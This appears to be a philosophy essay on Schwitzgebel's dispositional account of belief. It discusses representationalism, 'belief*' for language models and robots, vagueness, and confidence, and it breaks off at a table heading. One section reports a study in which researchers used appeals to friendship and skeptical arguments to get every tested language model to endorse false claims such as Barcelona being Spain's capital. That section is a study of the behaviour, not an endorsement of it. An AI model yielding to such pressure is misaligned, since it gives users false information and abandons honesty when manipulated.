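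Many more beliefs have only a remote connection to behavior, such as the belief that Napoleon died on St Helena or that the sun is just another star. Most people never do anything because of these. The one tendency that seems to remain is to say yes when somebody asks, and Moore and Botterill call the view that relies on it a "quiz-game version" of dispositionalism. Even then, a person who believes P may answer "What's it to you?", so the tendency has to be limited to people who want to be informative about P. That is very little for a belief to consist of, and it couldn't cover an animal's beliefs or a person's belief about what coffee smells like. This tendency would matter for language models too, because their conduct is mostly verbal.

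Moore and Botterill conclude that most beliefs have no stereotype, unlike traits such as being short-tempered, which show in definite ways. They compare Schwitzgebel to someone who defines the distance between two places by how long the journey takes on various kinds of transport, and treats limping as an exception.

The length of the list isn't a problem for Schwitzgebel, who claims only that people can tell on the spot whether a piece of behaviour fits. The quiz-game stereotype also leaves out the cognitive and phenomenal dispositions that he added to Ryle's account, which depend much less on what a person wants. Whatever her plans, a woman who believes it is 6.30 will tend to conclude that it isn't yet seven, and to feel surprised if she sees the sun high in the sky. A man who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena will be puzzled by a plaque marking a house in Paris as the place of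 his death. If he knows where St Helena is, he will conclude that Napoleon died a long way from France. The stereotype of this belief contains few actions but many inferences, so the claim that most beliefs have no stereotype is too strong.

The comparison with distance suggests a better objection. To work out what the man will infer about Napoleon, or how someone would act if she thought that Ed's bowling ball was full of custard, we start from the content of the belief and ask what follows from it. So the stereotype seems to follow from the content, as journey times follow from distances. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum similarly complain that Schwitzgebel never explains why a belief has the stereotype it has. He doesn't try to, because he is asking when it is right to say that someone has the belief. The omission does count against him if we want a theory of belief to explain how beliefs come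 to have their contents. Even so, the objection doesn't show that beliefs are stored states. We have to understand P to work out how a believer would behave, but it doesn't follow that the believer's mind contains a separate representation of P.

The two sides also have different beliefs in mind. Moore and Botterill hold that beliefs are information and not attitudes, so they say that the man who thinks he is God's gift to women is an example of an attitude, not a belief. When a reader of *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* raised the belief "I am a loser", Schwitzgebel agreed that its stereotype is murky and said it should be, because it isn't clear what it takes to believe such a thing. He said he originally designed his account for vague, trait-like cases like this one, and he contrasted them with stored information, such as the fact that Sacramento is the capital of California.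 His account is most convincing for the man who thinks he is God's gift to women, and theirs is most convincing for the Napoleon example.

### Which representation gets Cynthia off the couch?

In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel raises three problems for representationalists, who hold that beliefs are stored representations. One of them, the Problem of Causal Specification, concerns which representations produce a particular action. Cynthia is sitting on the couch, wants a beer and gets up to fetch one. If she did so because her mind retrieved a specific representation, it might have been that there is beer in the fridge, that there is Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door, or that there is cheap beer in the usual place. If nine features, such as location, brand and number, can each take ten values, there are a billion candidates.

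On the industrial-strength view, exactly one of these beliefs caused Cynthia's decision, or exactly two, or some other definite number. Schwitzgebel finds this absurd. Suppose someone says that Cynthia went to the kitchen because she believed there was beer in the fridge. It would be ridiculous to scan her brain and then tell him he was wrong because she actually believed there was Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door. Both descriptions are reasonable, and Schwitzgebel thinks that her decision, like the First World War, has no single correct description of its cause.

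A representationalist could say that Cynthia has one detailed map of the kitchen instead of a billion sentences. Schwitzgebel replies that too much follows from a map. Someone whose map contains a triangle may know no geometry, and so may not believe that its angles add up to 180 degrees. Cynthia also couldn't attend to all of a very detailed map at once, so her mind would have to pick out some part of it, and we could ask which part. Moore and Botterill are better placed here than Fodor, because they think the mind stores information in many formats, including maps, images and smells, and they don't claim that each belief corresponds to its own sentence. But if one map underlies a vast number of Cynthia's beliefs, they need some other way to say which of the things that follow from the map she believes.

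The view that beliefs are stored states leads to what Schwitzgebel calls the Problem of Tacit Belief. Cynthia believes that there are fewer than 100 bottles of beer in her fridge, and presumably also fewer than 101, fewer than 102, and so on without end. Her mind can't have stored all of these separately. In the 1970s and 1980s, representationalists began to distinguish a few core beliefs, which the mind stores, from tacit beliefs, which a person can quickly derive from the core ones. If Cynthia has stored the information that there are four bottles in the fridge door, she can derive the rest.

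Schwitzgebel objects that people can quickly derive many things that they don't yet believe. A number is divisible by 3 only if its digits add up to a multiple of 3. Anyone who knows this rule can work out in a moment that 112 isn't divisible by 3, but hardly anyone believed it before doing the sum. He adds that if any of a person's stored representations contradict each other, everything follows from them by standard logic, so she would tacitly believe everything. This objection is weaker, because the contradictory representations might be stored in separate fragments and never used together.

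Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take the stricter view that a person literally believes only what her mind has stored. They think experimenters can find out what that is by timing people's answers. Someone who has stored the information that there are eight planets, but not that there are fewer than 127, should be quicker to agree with the first statement than with the second. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could separate this difference from the time it takes to process the words and from other sources of difficulty. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum admit that raw speed isn't a reliable guide, since it may take longer to remember an old password than to work out something new and obvious. The line between stored and derived beliefs may still exist, but representationalists can't use it to tell us what Cynthia believes until someone has a good way of finding it.

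The third is the Problem of Indiscrete Belief, which concerns gradual change. *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* illustrates it with a forgotten name. In college, Schwitzgebel knew the last name of his roommate's best friend. Later he could have picked it out of a list, then less and less reliably, and in the end he forgot it. There was no precise moment when he lost the belief. If the mind either has the representation or lacks it, there should have been one, unless a representation can be half-stored, and Schwitzgebel asks what that would mean.

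Moore and Botterill can say that access faded while the name stayed in storage. That works as long as some prompt can bring the name back, but it doesn't explain when the name was finally lost from storage. They also suggest that some formats may degrade faster than others, which seems to mean that storage can decay. If it can, they don't need a precise moment of loss, but they have given up the sharp division between stored and not stored that made their theory look more definite than Schwitzgebel's.

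Moore and Botterill write that having a representation that P doesn't settle what a person "really believes", and they are comfortable with some vagueness about that. The representation might influence all of her thinking or just one subsystem, every day or once in a lifetime. They say that representationalists need no general rule for how far along these scales a person has to be. Schwitzgebel says much the same about how much of a stereotype a person has to match, so any objection that his phrase "close enough" is too vague to define belief will apply to them as well.

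The remaining dispute is whether the pattern or the mechanism should count as the belief when only one of them is present. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, Schwitzgebel imagines aliens who act, feel and reason exactly as believers do, though we know nothing about how their minds work. He says this should be enough for us to call them believers. A representationalist could agree that the aliens are believers, because such behaviour is excellent evidence of stored information. Schwitzgebel replies that someone who finds a representation wherever the right dispositions exist is a dispositionalist using misleading language, whereas someone who says in detail how the storage works is making a risky guess about the mind. He concedes that if Mandelbaum's guess proved exactly right, there would be a stronger scientific reason to use the word "belief" for the stored state, though perhaps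 not a decisive one.

The experiments that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe fall well short of that. They give psychologists good reason to study representations, and to distinguish cases like Ben's and Juliet's by their underlying states. But they don't show whether you still believe your old friend has a certain name when you can recall it only after hearing the story of a particular party. Even if a scanner could show that your brain still stored the name, Moore and Botterill would have no more of a rule for answering that question than Schwitzgebel does.

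## Belief without consciousness: Schwitzgebel's "belief*" for language models and robots

Ellen and Geraldine each have some dispositions of every kind and lack others, but a machine may lack one kind altogether. If a computer program has no conscious experience, it can't picture the beer in the fridge or feel surprise at finding the fridge empty, however well it answers questions. Schwitzgebel took up this problem in a blog post, *How We Will Decide that Large Language Models Have Beliefs* (2023), and returned to it in his paper on superficialism. The paper is in a 2025 volume of Semiotic Studies, but the issue came out on 27 March 2026, about a year after Schwitzgebel tried out the models he discusses.

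### What conscious experience adds

Schwitzgebel tests which dispositions matter by imagining cases where some are missing. He begins with an alien that has every disposition of someone who believes plaid dungarees are hideous. Like his other aliens, it seems to be a believer however strange its inner workings are, and he doesn't want to rule out a machine's beliefs because of strange inner workings either.

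If the creature has no experiences, whether it has the belief is much less clear. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary being that behaves just like a person but has no experiences, and Schwitzgebel thinks people probably disagree about whether zombies have beliefs. He expects people to be more reluctant to ascribe the belief when the experiences are wrong than when there are none. For example, someone might refuse to wear the dungarees but feel secret delight whenever she sees them, or seeing them might make her experience only the sound of a trumpet.

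He also gives a practical reason for counting experience as part of belief. You might want to know what your friend thinks of plaid dungarees to choose her birthday present, but also because your new boyfriend wears them and you wonder what she silently thinks of him. A notion of belief that covered only outward behaviour would leave out her silent judgement. Schwitzgebel concludes that a being with no experiences could at best be an in-between believer, because it would match one important part of the stereotype and depart sharply from another.

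Schwitzgebel is more lenient when behaviour is the missing part. If someone has all the right experiences but paralysis prevents her from acting, he thinks we would still say that she has the belief. He compares her to the philosopher Galen Strawson's imagined "weather watchers", which think and feel but cannot act. One might ask why a machine's lack of consciousness doesn't excuse its missing feelings in the same way. The paralysed woman would act if she recovered, whereas nothing is blocking the machine's feelings. That could justify treating her differently from the machine, but it doesn't cover the weather watchers, which have no power of action to recover. The difference in treatment seems to rest mainly on intuitions about cases, and Schwitzgebel admits that these diverge. He has no strong objection to defending a purely behavioural account on practical grounds, since we often care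 more about what people do than about their inner lives.

### Narrow and wide dispositionalism

Many dispositionalists leave experience out of their accounts of belief. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call their own view narrow dispositionalism, and call a view like Schwitzgebel's, which includes phenomenal dispositions, wide dispositionalism. They ask whether an AI system's life could go well or badly for it, which on several theories of wellbeing depends partly on whether the system has beliefs and desires.

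Their main examples are language agents, which are programs that use a language model to act over longer periods. In 2023, Joon Sung Park and his colleagues created a simulated town called Smallville and gave each agent living there a backstory, goals and a file of memories. As an agent went about the town, its program added observations to the file in ordinary English. The language model then picked out the important memories, drew general conclusions from them and wrote a plan for the next day. One agent, whose backstory included the goal of giving a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents, asked them what they would like to do there, and used their answers in its plans.

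Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that narrow dispositionalists have to accept that such an agent has beliefs and desires. They quote Robert Stalnaker's 1984 definition, on which someone believes P if she tends to act in ways that would generally get her what she wants if P and her other beliefs were true. The party planner acts this way. The best candidates for its beliefs are sentences in its memory file, which makes the file a fairly literal belief box. But narrow dispositionalists care whether those sentences, together with the rest of the program, give the agent the right tendencies. On Stalnaker's theory, even a basic program that learns by trial and error could have beliefs, if it responds to changes in its surroundings in ways that promote its goals.

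Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini read Schwitzgebel as a wide dispositionalist, who requires conscious experience for a clear case of belief. On this view, an unconscious language agent with the right behavioural and cognitive dispositions would be a borderline believer. They prefer the narrow view, which leaves out experience. They argue that if an advanced alien species contacted us, we could know that its members had beliefs while still being unsure whether they were conscious. They also object that Schwitzgebel has never argued that including experience explains more than a narrow view that already includes cognitive dispositions.

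The example of the aliens is persuasive, because we would start talking about what they believed long before anyone had settled whether they were conscious. Schwitzgebel could reply that we would be assuming they had experiences, as we do with people, and that we might be less confident in their beliefs if we learned that they had none. The complaint about explanation seems fair, but it doesn't address his reason for including experience. He thinks that when we ask what a friend believes, we are also asking what she thinks and feels, and he doesn't claim that feelings are needed to predict what she will do.

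*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) also separates belief from consciousness. It defends the view that our everyday practice of ascribing mental states gives us some reason, though not a conclusive one, to ascribe beliefs to language models, because we can understand belief in a way that assumes little about the nature of the mind. Ascribing consciousness to them requires more caution. Schwitzgebel thinks the ordinary notion of belief assumes too much about experience to be applied to language models in this way, so he introduces a second notion that assumes less.

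### Five conditions for belief*

In 2023, Schwitzgebel presumed that language models were not conscious, but in the later paper he is neutral about AI systems generally. He expects the present consensus that they aren't meaningfully conscious to break down, perhaps soon, and doubts that researchers will reach a new one for a long time. People will still want to tell one another what a given model is likely to answer, and "believes" and "knows" are convenient words for this. He therefore proposes the term belief*, with an asterisk, for a state that has the behavioural side of belief, whether or not the system is conscious. He notes that psychologists invented the concepts "narcissist" and "extravert" in much the same way.

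Belief* requires the right behavioural dispositions, and cognitive dispositions that one can describe in terms of behaviour, but not experience. A language model's behaviour is the text it outputs. The table gives Schwitzgebel's five conditions for a model to believe* that P, and illustrates each with the statement that Paris is the capital of France.

| Condition | What the model tends to do | Illustration |
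|---|---|---|
| Consistent answers | Consistently output P, or something to the same effect, when a user asks about it directly | It answers "Paris" when a user asks for the capital of France |
| Use when relevant | Frequently output P, or text consistent with it, when P bears on something else it is writing | It mentions Paris when a user asks where to find France's national ministries |
| Rare denial | Rarely deny P, claim not to know it, or deny what plainly follows from it | It doesn't write that France has no capital |
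| Inference | Commonly output what plainly follows from P and its other beliefs*, or enter a state that makes this output easier later, when the conclusion matters to what it is writing | Told that a woman lives in the French capital, it treats her as living in Paris |
| Stability | Keep these tendencies unless someone presents new evidence against P | It still answers "Paris" after a user insists on Nice |

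Schwitzgebel corrected the condition on denial between the blog post and the paper. The 2023 version required that the model rarely deny statements that imply P. But "Paris and Lyon are both capitals of France" implies that Paris is a capital of France, and a model that believes* the truth about Paris ought to deny the whole statement. The paper refers instead to statements that follow from P.

The stability condition is new in the paper. The blog post only discussed informally whether an answer survived some jostling. Without this condition, a model could count as believing* something that any user could talk it out of in the next message. The exception for evidence also matters, because a believer who ignored good evidence would match the stereotype of a stubborn person better than that of a reasonable one.

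Two of the conditions mention the model's other beliefs*, so the definition may look circular. Schwitzgebel responds by defining the whole network of states together, by how the states lead to one another and to behaviour, a method philosophers call Ramsification. Similarly, "king", "check" and "checkmate" are explained together in the rules of chess, and nobody needs to understand one term completely before learning the others.

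Belief* is close to what narrow dispositionalists call belief, but Schwitzgebel's five conditions for a language model don't include desires. On Stalnaker's definition, a believer acts so as to satisfy its desires, which a party-planning agent plausibly does. A model that only answers questions could meet all five conditions without clearly wanting anything. Leaving out desires also lets Schwitzgebel avoid Chisholm's problem that what a believer does depends on what she wants, but only because he has already limited the relevant behaviour to producing text on a subject.

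### Paris, manganese and waffles

Schwitzgebel's best case for belief* is the statement that Paris is the capital of France. When he suggested to GPT-4 in 2023 that the capital was Nice, the model contradicted him. It also used the fact that Paris is the capital to recommend places for a tourist who wanted to avoid the capital. These exchanges cover more of the table than a correct quiz answer would, since they involve inference and some resistance to pressure.

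The models did worse on the periodic table. The question was which element is two places to the right of manganese, and the answer is cobalt. In 2023, GPT-4 first answered iron, which is one place to the right, then switched without explanation to technetium, which is directly below manganese. On 11 March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It answered iron, added that the element must have atomic number 27, "which is iron", then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27 and concluded that the answer was cobalt. On other occasions it was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

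This is a failure of inference as well as consistency. The model gave the correct atomic numbers for all three elements, and the right answer follows from them, but it had already given a different answer. A person who knew the three numbers might have no belief about which element is two places from manganese until she counted, so the lack of a settled belief* isn't strange in itself. But she would normally count before answering, or say she wasn't sure. The model gave a firm answer each time, and Schwitzgebel says such output suggests a belief* that probably isn't there.

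Schwitzgebel also asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 4.5 whether waffles are better than eggs. It sometimes chose waffles and sometimes eggs, sometimes declined to choose until he pressed it, and reversed itself. Plenty of people have no settled view on this either and might answer differently on different days. So the example shows only that the model has no belief* on this subject, not that it is a poor believer* in general.

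He concludes that current models "do not meet these conditions as a general matter". They make things up too often, change their answers, lose track of what they said earlier and draw inconsistent inferences. He reports only a few informal exchanges with models that have since been replaced, so this is a judgement about early 2025, and later measurements may change it. He makes an exception for widely shared knowledge, such as the fact about Paris, where he finds the models' stability excellent. He thinks the match there is probably enough for belief*, since people aren't perfectly consistent either. Finding where a model's beliefs* end and its "wobbly responding" begins is a practical problem, and he doesn't think any sharp criterion will solve it.

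### Can a user talk a model out of a capital city?

In an advance version of the paper, Schwitzgebel stated the claim about Paris without a caveat. The final version refers readers to *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* by Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), which he cites as "Do LLMs Have Beliefs?". They call a belief core if a person normally protects it, even when she can't answer an argument against it, because so many other beliefs depend on it. They asked whether language models protect any of their statements in this way.

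The researchers tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026, using five false statements. These were that Barcelona is the capital of Spain (the closest to Schwitzgebel's example), that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that evolution is false and that 2 + 2 = 5. The models at first rejected the false statement. The researchers then applied pressure without offering any evidence about the statement. They appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model trained on text can't really know anything, used its earlier concessions against it, and criticised its habits of argument. They counted a model as having given way if it endorsed the false statement or openly suspended judgement about the true one.

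Sokol and colleagues got every model to give way. The October models usually did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to the relationship were enough to move all eight October models. Some, including a Gemini model and DeepSeek Reasoner, accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the user established that they were "friends" who should trust each other. Several of the February models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, resisted these appeals but gave way later, when the researchers argued that a model that can't check its own reasoning has no grounds for rejecting any particular claim, or when they attacked how the model was arguing.

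These results count against the stability condition, because friendship isn't evidence about where Spain's government sits. A model that agrees that Barcelona is the capital also violates the condition on denial during that conversation. But Schwitzgebel's conditions describe what a model does consistently, rarely or commonly, and the experiment wasn't designed to measure how often the models agreed with the false claim. The researchers ran each conversation five times and counted agreement in one run as a failure. They also describe the procedure inconsistently, saying in one place that every conversation continues for twenty turns whatever the model answers, and in another that it stops as soon as the model agrees.

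It is also hard to tell whether a model that gives way has lost a belief* or is humouring the user. A tired man might agree that Barcelona is the capital of Spain to end an argument with a friend, and we would excuse the remark if he went on booking flights to Madrid for meetings with the government. Sokol and colleagues didn't count answers that a model marked as hypothetical or accommodating, but they accept that a model might go along with a user without marking it. After one model agreed that the Earth was flat, it described ships receding into the distance and a sun circling overhead like a lamp. The change had spread to other statements, as a change of belief would, but a good storyteller could have written the same descriptions without believing them.

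The researchers didn't test any people, so we don't know how many would keep their beliefs. They note that no model protected a belief in what they regard as the natural way, by admitting that it couldn't answer the sceptic and keeping the belief anyway. A philosophy student who can't prove that she isn't dreaming usually still thinks that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

Sokol and colleagues also set a higher bar than Schwitzgebel does. Someone can believe that a friend lives in Germany without defending the belief against every argument, and Sokol and colleagues call the fact about Madrid the most peripheral of their five. Each conversation also began with a fresh instance, so what one instance conceded had no effect on the next. It may therefore be right to say that a model believes* Madrid is the capital of Spain, but wrong to say it of a particular instance that a user has spent twenty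 messages wearing down. A belief* that holds for the model but not for every instance is probably good enough for someone planning a trip, but not for someone who needs the model to keep to the facts when a user is trying to manipulate it.

### The robot and the pills

A text-only model can't show most of the behaviour in the beer stereotype, because it can't walk to the fridge or hand anyone a bottle. Schwitzgebel therefore thinks talk of belief will be even harder to avoid with robots. In his main example, a nursing assistant robot brings a client her pills. We can usefully say that the robot "knows" where the pills are if it goes straight to the right drawer, and that it doesn't know if it has to search the room.

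Suppose that someone moves the pills while the robot is away. Schwitzgebel borrows this set-up from the false-belief task in developmental psychology, in which a child has to work out that a person who didn't see an object being moved will look for it in the old place. When it is time for the pills, the robot goes to the drawer where it left them. We can explain this by saying that the robot thinks they are still there, but not by saying where they really are.

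Going to the wrong drawer isn't enough by itself, since a machine that just repeated yesterday's route would do the same. Schwitzgebel adds that a sophisticated robot would tell others that the pills were in the drawer. If it found the drawer empty, it would ask whether somebody had moved them, then search or call for help. At the very least, it wouldn't hold out an empty hand to the client. These responses fit together as a believer's would, and they match several rows of the beer table that a text-only model can't.

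The robot still may not feel any surprise at the empty drawer, so Schwitzgebel classes such robots as "at best in-between cases of believers". But he counts them as paradigm cases of believers*, though he expects people to stop bothering with the asterisk. To ascribe a belief*, he requires only that the match be good enough, in the relevant respects, for the purposes at hand. A nurse who wants to know whether the client will get her pills on time can say that the robot thinks they are in the second drawer, and then move them back.

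## Is "close enough" too vague to define belief?

The robot believes* that the pills are in the second drawer if its dispositions match a stereotype closely enough, and the same goes for a person's beliefs. A critic could say that this defines nothing, because "closely enough" doesn't specify where believing stops. The phrase leaves open how many dispositions a believer needs, which are central, whether she has a given disposition at all, and whose idea of the stereotype counts.

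### Four sources of vagueness

Counting dispositions, which seems the simplest way to measure a match, can give odd results. Rowbottom (2007), in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, finds nine dispositions in Ryle's description of someone who believes that the ice is thin. A malicious skater who hopes to see somebody fall through is sure that the ice is thin, but he has only five of the nine because he doesn't tell other people, agree with those who say it's thin, contradict those who say it's safe, or warn anyone. Schwitzgebel would excuse the four missing dispositions, so the skater would score five out of five.

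Rowbottom also asks how anyone could measure a proportion of the dispositions if there are infinitely many. This is harder to answer, since Schwitzgebel says the list goes on indefinitely. He could give up proportions and say only that one person matches the stereotype better than another if she has all the stereotypical dispositions the other has and some more. But this wouldn't rank two people who each have a disposition the other lacks.

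Agreeing on a number wouldn't tell us which dispositions matter most. Almost everyone would agree that saying there is beer in the fridge is close to the centre of the stereotype. Offering a beer to a guest is less clearly central, because it seems to depend as much on generosity as on belief. Schwitzgebel accepts that people will disagree about the less central dispositions, as they do about what a typical chair is like.

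It can also be unclear whether someone has a particular disposition. Suppose a woman offers a beer to six thirsty guests out of ten, and nothing excuses her failure to offer one to the other four. We could say either that she tends to offer beer or that she doesn't. Rowbottom makes a related point about Konstantin, the old friend whose name Schwitzgebel gradually forgets. Even in their student days, Schwitzgebel would have failed to recall the name if he had been blind drunk, so it seems that he never fully believed that this was his friend's name, and that nobody fully believes anything. Schwitzgebel can excuse drunkenness, as he excuses a blackout. But he regards distraction as a weaker excuse, and he says deviations run from clearly excused to clearly unexcused, with vague cases in between.

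People also differ in what they associate with a belief. Schwitzgebel admits that assigning one stereotype to each belief is a simplification, and by default he relies on the judgement of well-educated English speakers. Even a single judge will associate different dispositions with a belief depending on which believer she has in mind. Owens (2014) argues in *A Defence of Dispositionalism* that the phrase "apt to associate" is therefore ambiguous. It might mean the dispositions we expect of a believer when we know nothing else about her. This reading works well for the belief about the beer, because most people who want a beer or have a thirsty guest behave in much the same way. It works badly for the belief that Jill is single. How a person with this belief will act when Jill comes to dinner depends on his age, whether he is married and whether he likes her. Asking her out seems to be evidence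 that he thinks she is single, but we don't expect it of believers in general.

Owens's best example is the belief that this week's winning lottery numbers are 4, 7, 14, 34, 35 and 40. The typical believer feels slightly deflated and throws her ticket away. About one in fourteen million has the winning ticket, feels elated and calls her friends. She departs from the typical pattern almost completely, yet nobody would doubt that she has the belief.

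On Owens's other reading, the stereotype includes what we would expect of any believer, depending on her traits and other beliefs. A generous believer offers the beer, a miser hides it, and someone who thinks there is a million-dollar prize for beer owners who can sing *My Way* standing on their heads will try to do so. Schwitzgebel suggested something like this to Owens in 2011, along with "mini-stereotypes" for different types of people. Owens objects that this leaves nothing to excuse, since the miser no longer deviates from the stereotype. He concludes that we should stop matching people to stereotypes one belief at a time and instead ask whether a person's whole profile is what we would expect given all her beliefs, desires and traits.

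The loss of excuses doesn't seem serious. Schwitzgebel already suggests treating excuses as unstated "if" clauses, and it makes little difference whether we write a condition into the disposition or mention it afterwards. But Owens is right that we can't judge one belief without assuming a good deal about the rest of the person, and this adds to the vagueness. If it's unclear whether Joe is stingy, it's also unclear whether his failure to offer a beer counts against his believing that he has any.

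### Taking away one disposition at a time

The sorites, an old philosophical argument, turns this kind of vagueness into a contradiction. Its name comes from the Greek word for a heap, because the original version removes grains of sand from a heap one by one. Suppose Marta has every disposition in the stereotype for believing that there is beer in her fridge. Then she loses one, so that an advertisement for lager no longer makes her think of the beer at home. She surely still believes it's there. She loses another, so that she forgets to allow for the beer when she wonders whether a turkey will fit in the fridge. She still believes it. If losing one disposition never ends the belief, Marta would still believe there is beer in her fridge after losing all of them, yet someone with none of these dispositions doesn't believe it.

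1. Someone with all the dispositions in the stereotype believes that there is beer in her fridge.
2. If someone believes this, so does anyone who differs from her only in lacking one more of the dispositions.
3. Therefore, someone with none of the dispositions believes it.

Schwitzgebel accepts the first statement and denies the third, so he has to reject the second. But rejecting it seems to mean that there is some disposition whose loss turns Marta from a believer into a non-believer, and he thinks there is no such sharp cutoff. It doesn't help to say that there are too many dispositions to remove one at a time, because we could remove them in small clusters, or weaken each one slightly at every step, and no step would seem large enough to end the belief.

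Fixing the context doesn't remove the vagueness either. If Marta's guest wants to know only whether she will offer him a drink, some of her dispositions stop mattering, but we can still weaken the others gradually.

If vagueness disqualifies Schwitzgebel's dispositionalist definition of belief, it also disqualifies rival definitions. He points out that a functionalist, who defines belief by its typical causes and effects, has to allow that a state can have some of those causes and effects and lack others. The same goes for interpretationists, who hold that to believe something is to behave in ways that ascribing the belief helps us understand. Representationalists face the same problem, as Moore and Botterill's account showed.

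### What to say about the middle cases

Suppose that Marta has lost about half of her dispositions. Philosophers who study vagueness would describe her in at least three ways.

Epistemicists, most famously Timothy Williamson, hold that every vague word has a sharp boundary that we can't discover. On their view, Marta stopped believing at an exact point, perhaps when she lost the 437th disposition, but nobody can know where that point was.

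Epistemicism might seem to contradict Schwitzgebel's claim that once we have described a person's dispositions, there are no further facts to report. An epistemicist could reply that she is adding only an unknown fact about where the word "believes" stops applying, not a fact about Marta's mind. But Schwitzgebel also says that his cases aren't meant to depend on a lack of knowledge, whereas an epistemicist has to say that we don't know the correct classification of Ellen and Geraldine.

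Supervaluationists say that a vague word can be made precise in many acceptable ways. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Ellen, for example, passed the threshold for believing the rule about Spanish nouns on two sets of weights and failed it on the third. If all three are acceptable, it's neither true nor false that she believes the rule. Supervaluationists reject the second statement in the sorites because every way of making "believes" precise puts the boundary somewhere. They don't have to say where, because different ways put it in different places. They therefore accept the odd-sounding result that some step ends Marta's belief, though this isn't true of any particular step.

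Degree theorists say that truth comes in degrees from 0 to 1. Suppose the argument has a thousand steps, and "Marta believes that there is beer in her fridge" becomes 0.001 less true at each one. On a standard version of the theory, each claim that "if she believed it one step earlier, she still believes it now" is 0.999 true. We accept each claim because it's almost perfectly true, but a thousand tiny shortfalls add up to a false conclusion.

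A degree theory fits the gradual way beliefs come and go, and it doesn't need a hidden boundary. But it gives each in-between case a single number, while Schwitzgebel thinks these cases differ along many dimensions. There may be no answer to whether the forgetful owner is closer to believing than the man who says there is beer but never looks for it, yet giving each a number would imply that there is.

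Supervaluationism fits best with the claim that no hidden fact remains. It also fits Schwitzgebel's statement that in-between believers don't "determinately" believe or fail to believe, but he doesn't commit himself to it. In a note to *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, he says that we should choose a logic to suit the subject, and that he finds it convenient here to drop the law of the excluded middle, which holds that every statement of the form "P or not P" is true. Supervaluationists keep that law. They hold that "Geraldine believes that Adam smokes or she doesn't" is true, even though neither half of the sentence is true.

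For readers who want every statement to be true or false, Schwitzgebel says we could count "she believes it" as true only in the clear cases and false in all the others, then add that some people in those other cases "in-between believe" it. He warns that this only moves the vagueness, because some people will be on the border between believing and in-between believing.

### Match is not confidence

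Perhaps Marta is just unsure whether she has any beer. Philosophers often represent a person's confidence in a statement by a number from 0 (certain it's false) to 1 (certain it's true). Schwarz, in *Beliefs, degrees of belief, and earthquakes*, suspects that there is no such thing as ungraded belief. He compares degrees of belief to the magnitudes of earthquakes, which are measured on a partly conventional scale. If he's right, we might be able to talk about confidence instead of stereotypes.

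Schwitzgebel says that a person matches the stereotype for a belief less closely as her confidence falls. If Joe is only about 75 per cent sure that he has beer, he will hesitate to say so, and may refuse to if being wrong would have bad consequences for him. He'll offer to check instead of offering a beer, and he won't be very surprised if there isn't any.

People can match a stereotype badly without being unsure. Schwitzgebel points out that someone who has half forgotten a telephone number may be very confident of it when prompted and have no idea otherwise. Joe, if he thinks that Budweiser isn't a kind of beer, may be certain that his fridge is full of Budweiser and certain that it contains no beer. Someone can also match a stereotype perfectly while being unsure. A woman who says that rain is as likely as not, packs an umbrella to be safe, and isn't surprised by either rain or dry weather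 clearly believes that rain is as likely as not.

In *In-Between Believing* (2001), Schwitzgebel suggested that an approach based on degrees of confidence couldn't handle cases like Ellen's. In reply, Rowbottom suggests that people like her have high confidence in some situations and low confidence in others, rather than middling confidence throughout. He points out that this is consistent if they have different information in each situation. In his notation, D(p, B) = 0 and D(p, B1) = 1, where D is the person's degree of belief in p given background information B or B1. Similarly, you might be sure that a friend is at home when her lights are on and sure that she's out when they're off.

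Rowbottom also doubts that strong feelings are a good guide to confidence. He quotes the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1926 that "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted" and proposed measuring belief by how people bet. So Antonio's elation in church may not show that he is more confident there that God exists. Rowbottom thinks that even if Antonio's bets did change with his mood, this would show only that degrees of belief can be unstable.

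A confidence level that varies over time is a much better proposal than middling confidence. Schwitzgebel objects that it doesn't tell us a person's general attitude when her mind is on something else, the difficulty he raised about Geraldine at work. He also argues that two conflicting reactions can occur together. In his version of Juliet's case, she sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but tends to underrate her black students. She might mark a black student's essay on racial equality too low while agreeing with its conclusion. Her agreement suggests high confidence that the races are equal and her marking suggests low confidence, so a single number can't fit both reactions, even if it varies over time.

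Rowbottom could give Juliet several numbers, one for each kind of response in each kind of situation. But that would be a list of how she tends to respond in different circumstances, which Schwitzgebel calls a dispositional profile.

### Knowing and lying

Vagueness in the word "belief" matters more if other concepts depend on belief. Most philosophers hold that a person who knows something also believes it, and a common definition of lying is saying what you believe to be false. Suppose the head teacher asks Geraldine whether Adam has ever smoked marijuana, and she says no. Whether she has lied seems to depend on whether she believes that he has. If she only half-matches the stereotype for that belief, the head teacher doesn't know whether to accuse her of lying. People seldom ask whether someone lied or knew unless there is some doubt, so unclear cases matter even if most beliefs are clear.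 A critic can conclude that Schwitzgebel has to give up either his account or the ordinary principles about knowing and lying, and that the principles are much more secure.

A principle can be true even when its terms are vague. "Anyone who is very tall is tall" is true because wherever we draw the line for "tall", the line for "very tall" will be higher. "Anyone who knows that P believes that P" could be true in the same way. But vagueness does affect our verdicts on particular people. If knowing requires believing, and Ben is only an in-between believer that the bridge is closed as he drives towards it, then he can't be a clear case of someone who knows that it's closed. Yet his wife could naturally say, "You know the bridge is closed."

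Schwitzgebel responds that knowing doesn't require clear-cut belief, because knowing is a capacity and believing is a tendency. Ben can use the information about the bridge, but he doesn't reliably do so.

Ordinary speakers' answers give this view some support. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, gave short stories to passers-by at the University of Wisconsin. Each person read one story and said either whether the character knew something or whether the character believed it. Thirty people answered each version, and the table gives the share who said yes.

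| Story | Knows | Believes |
|---|---|---|
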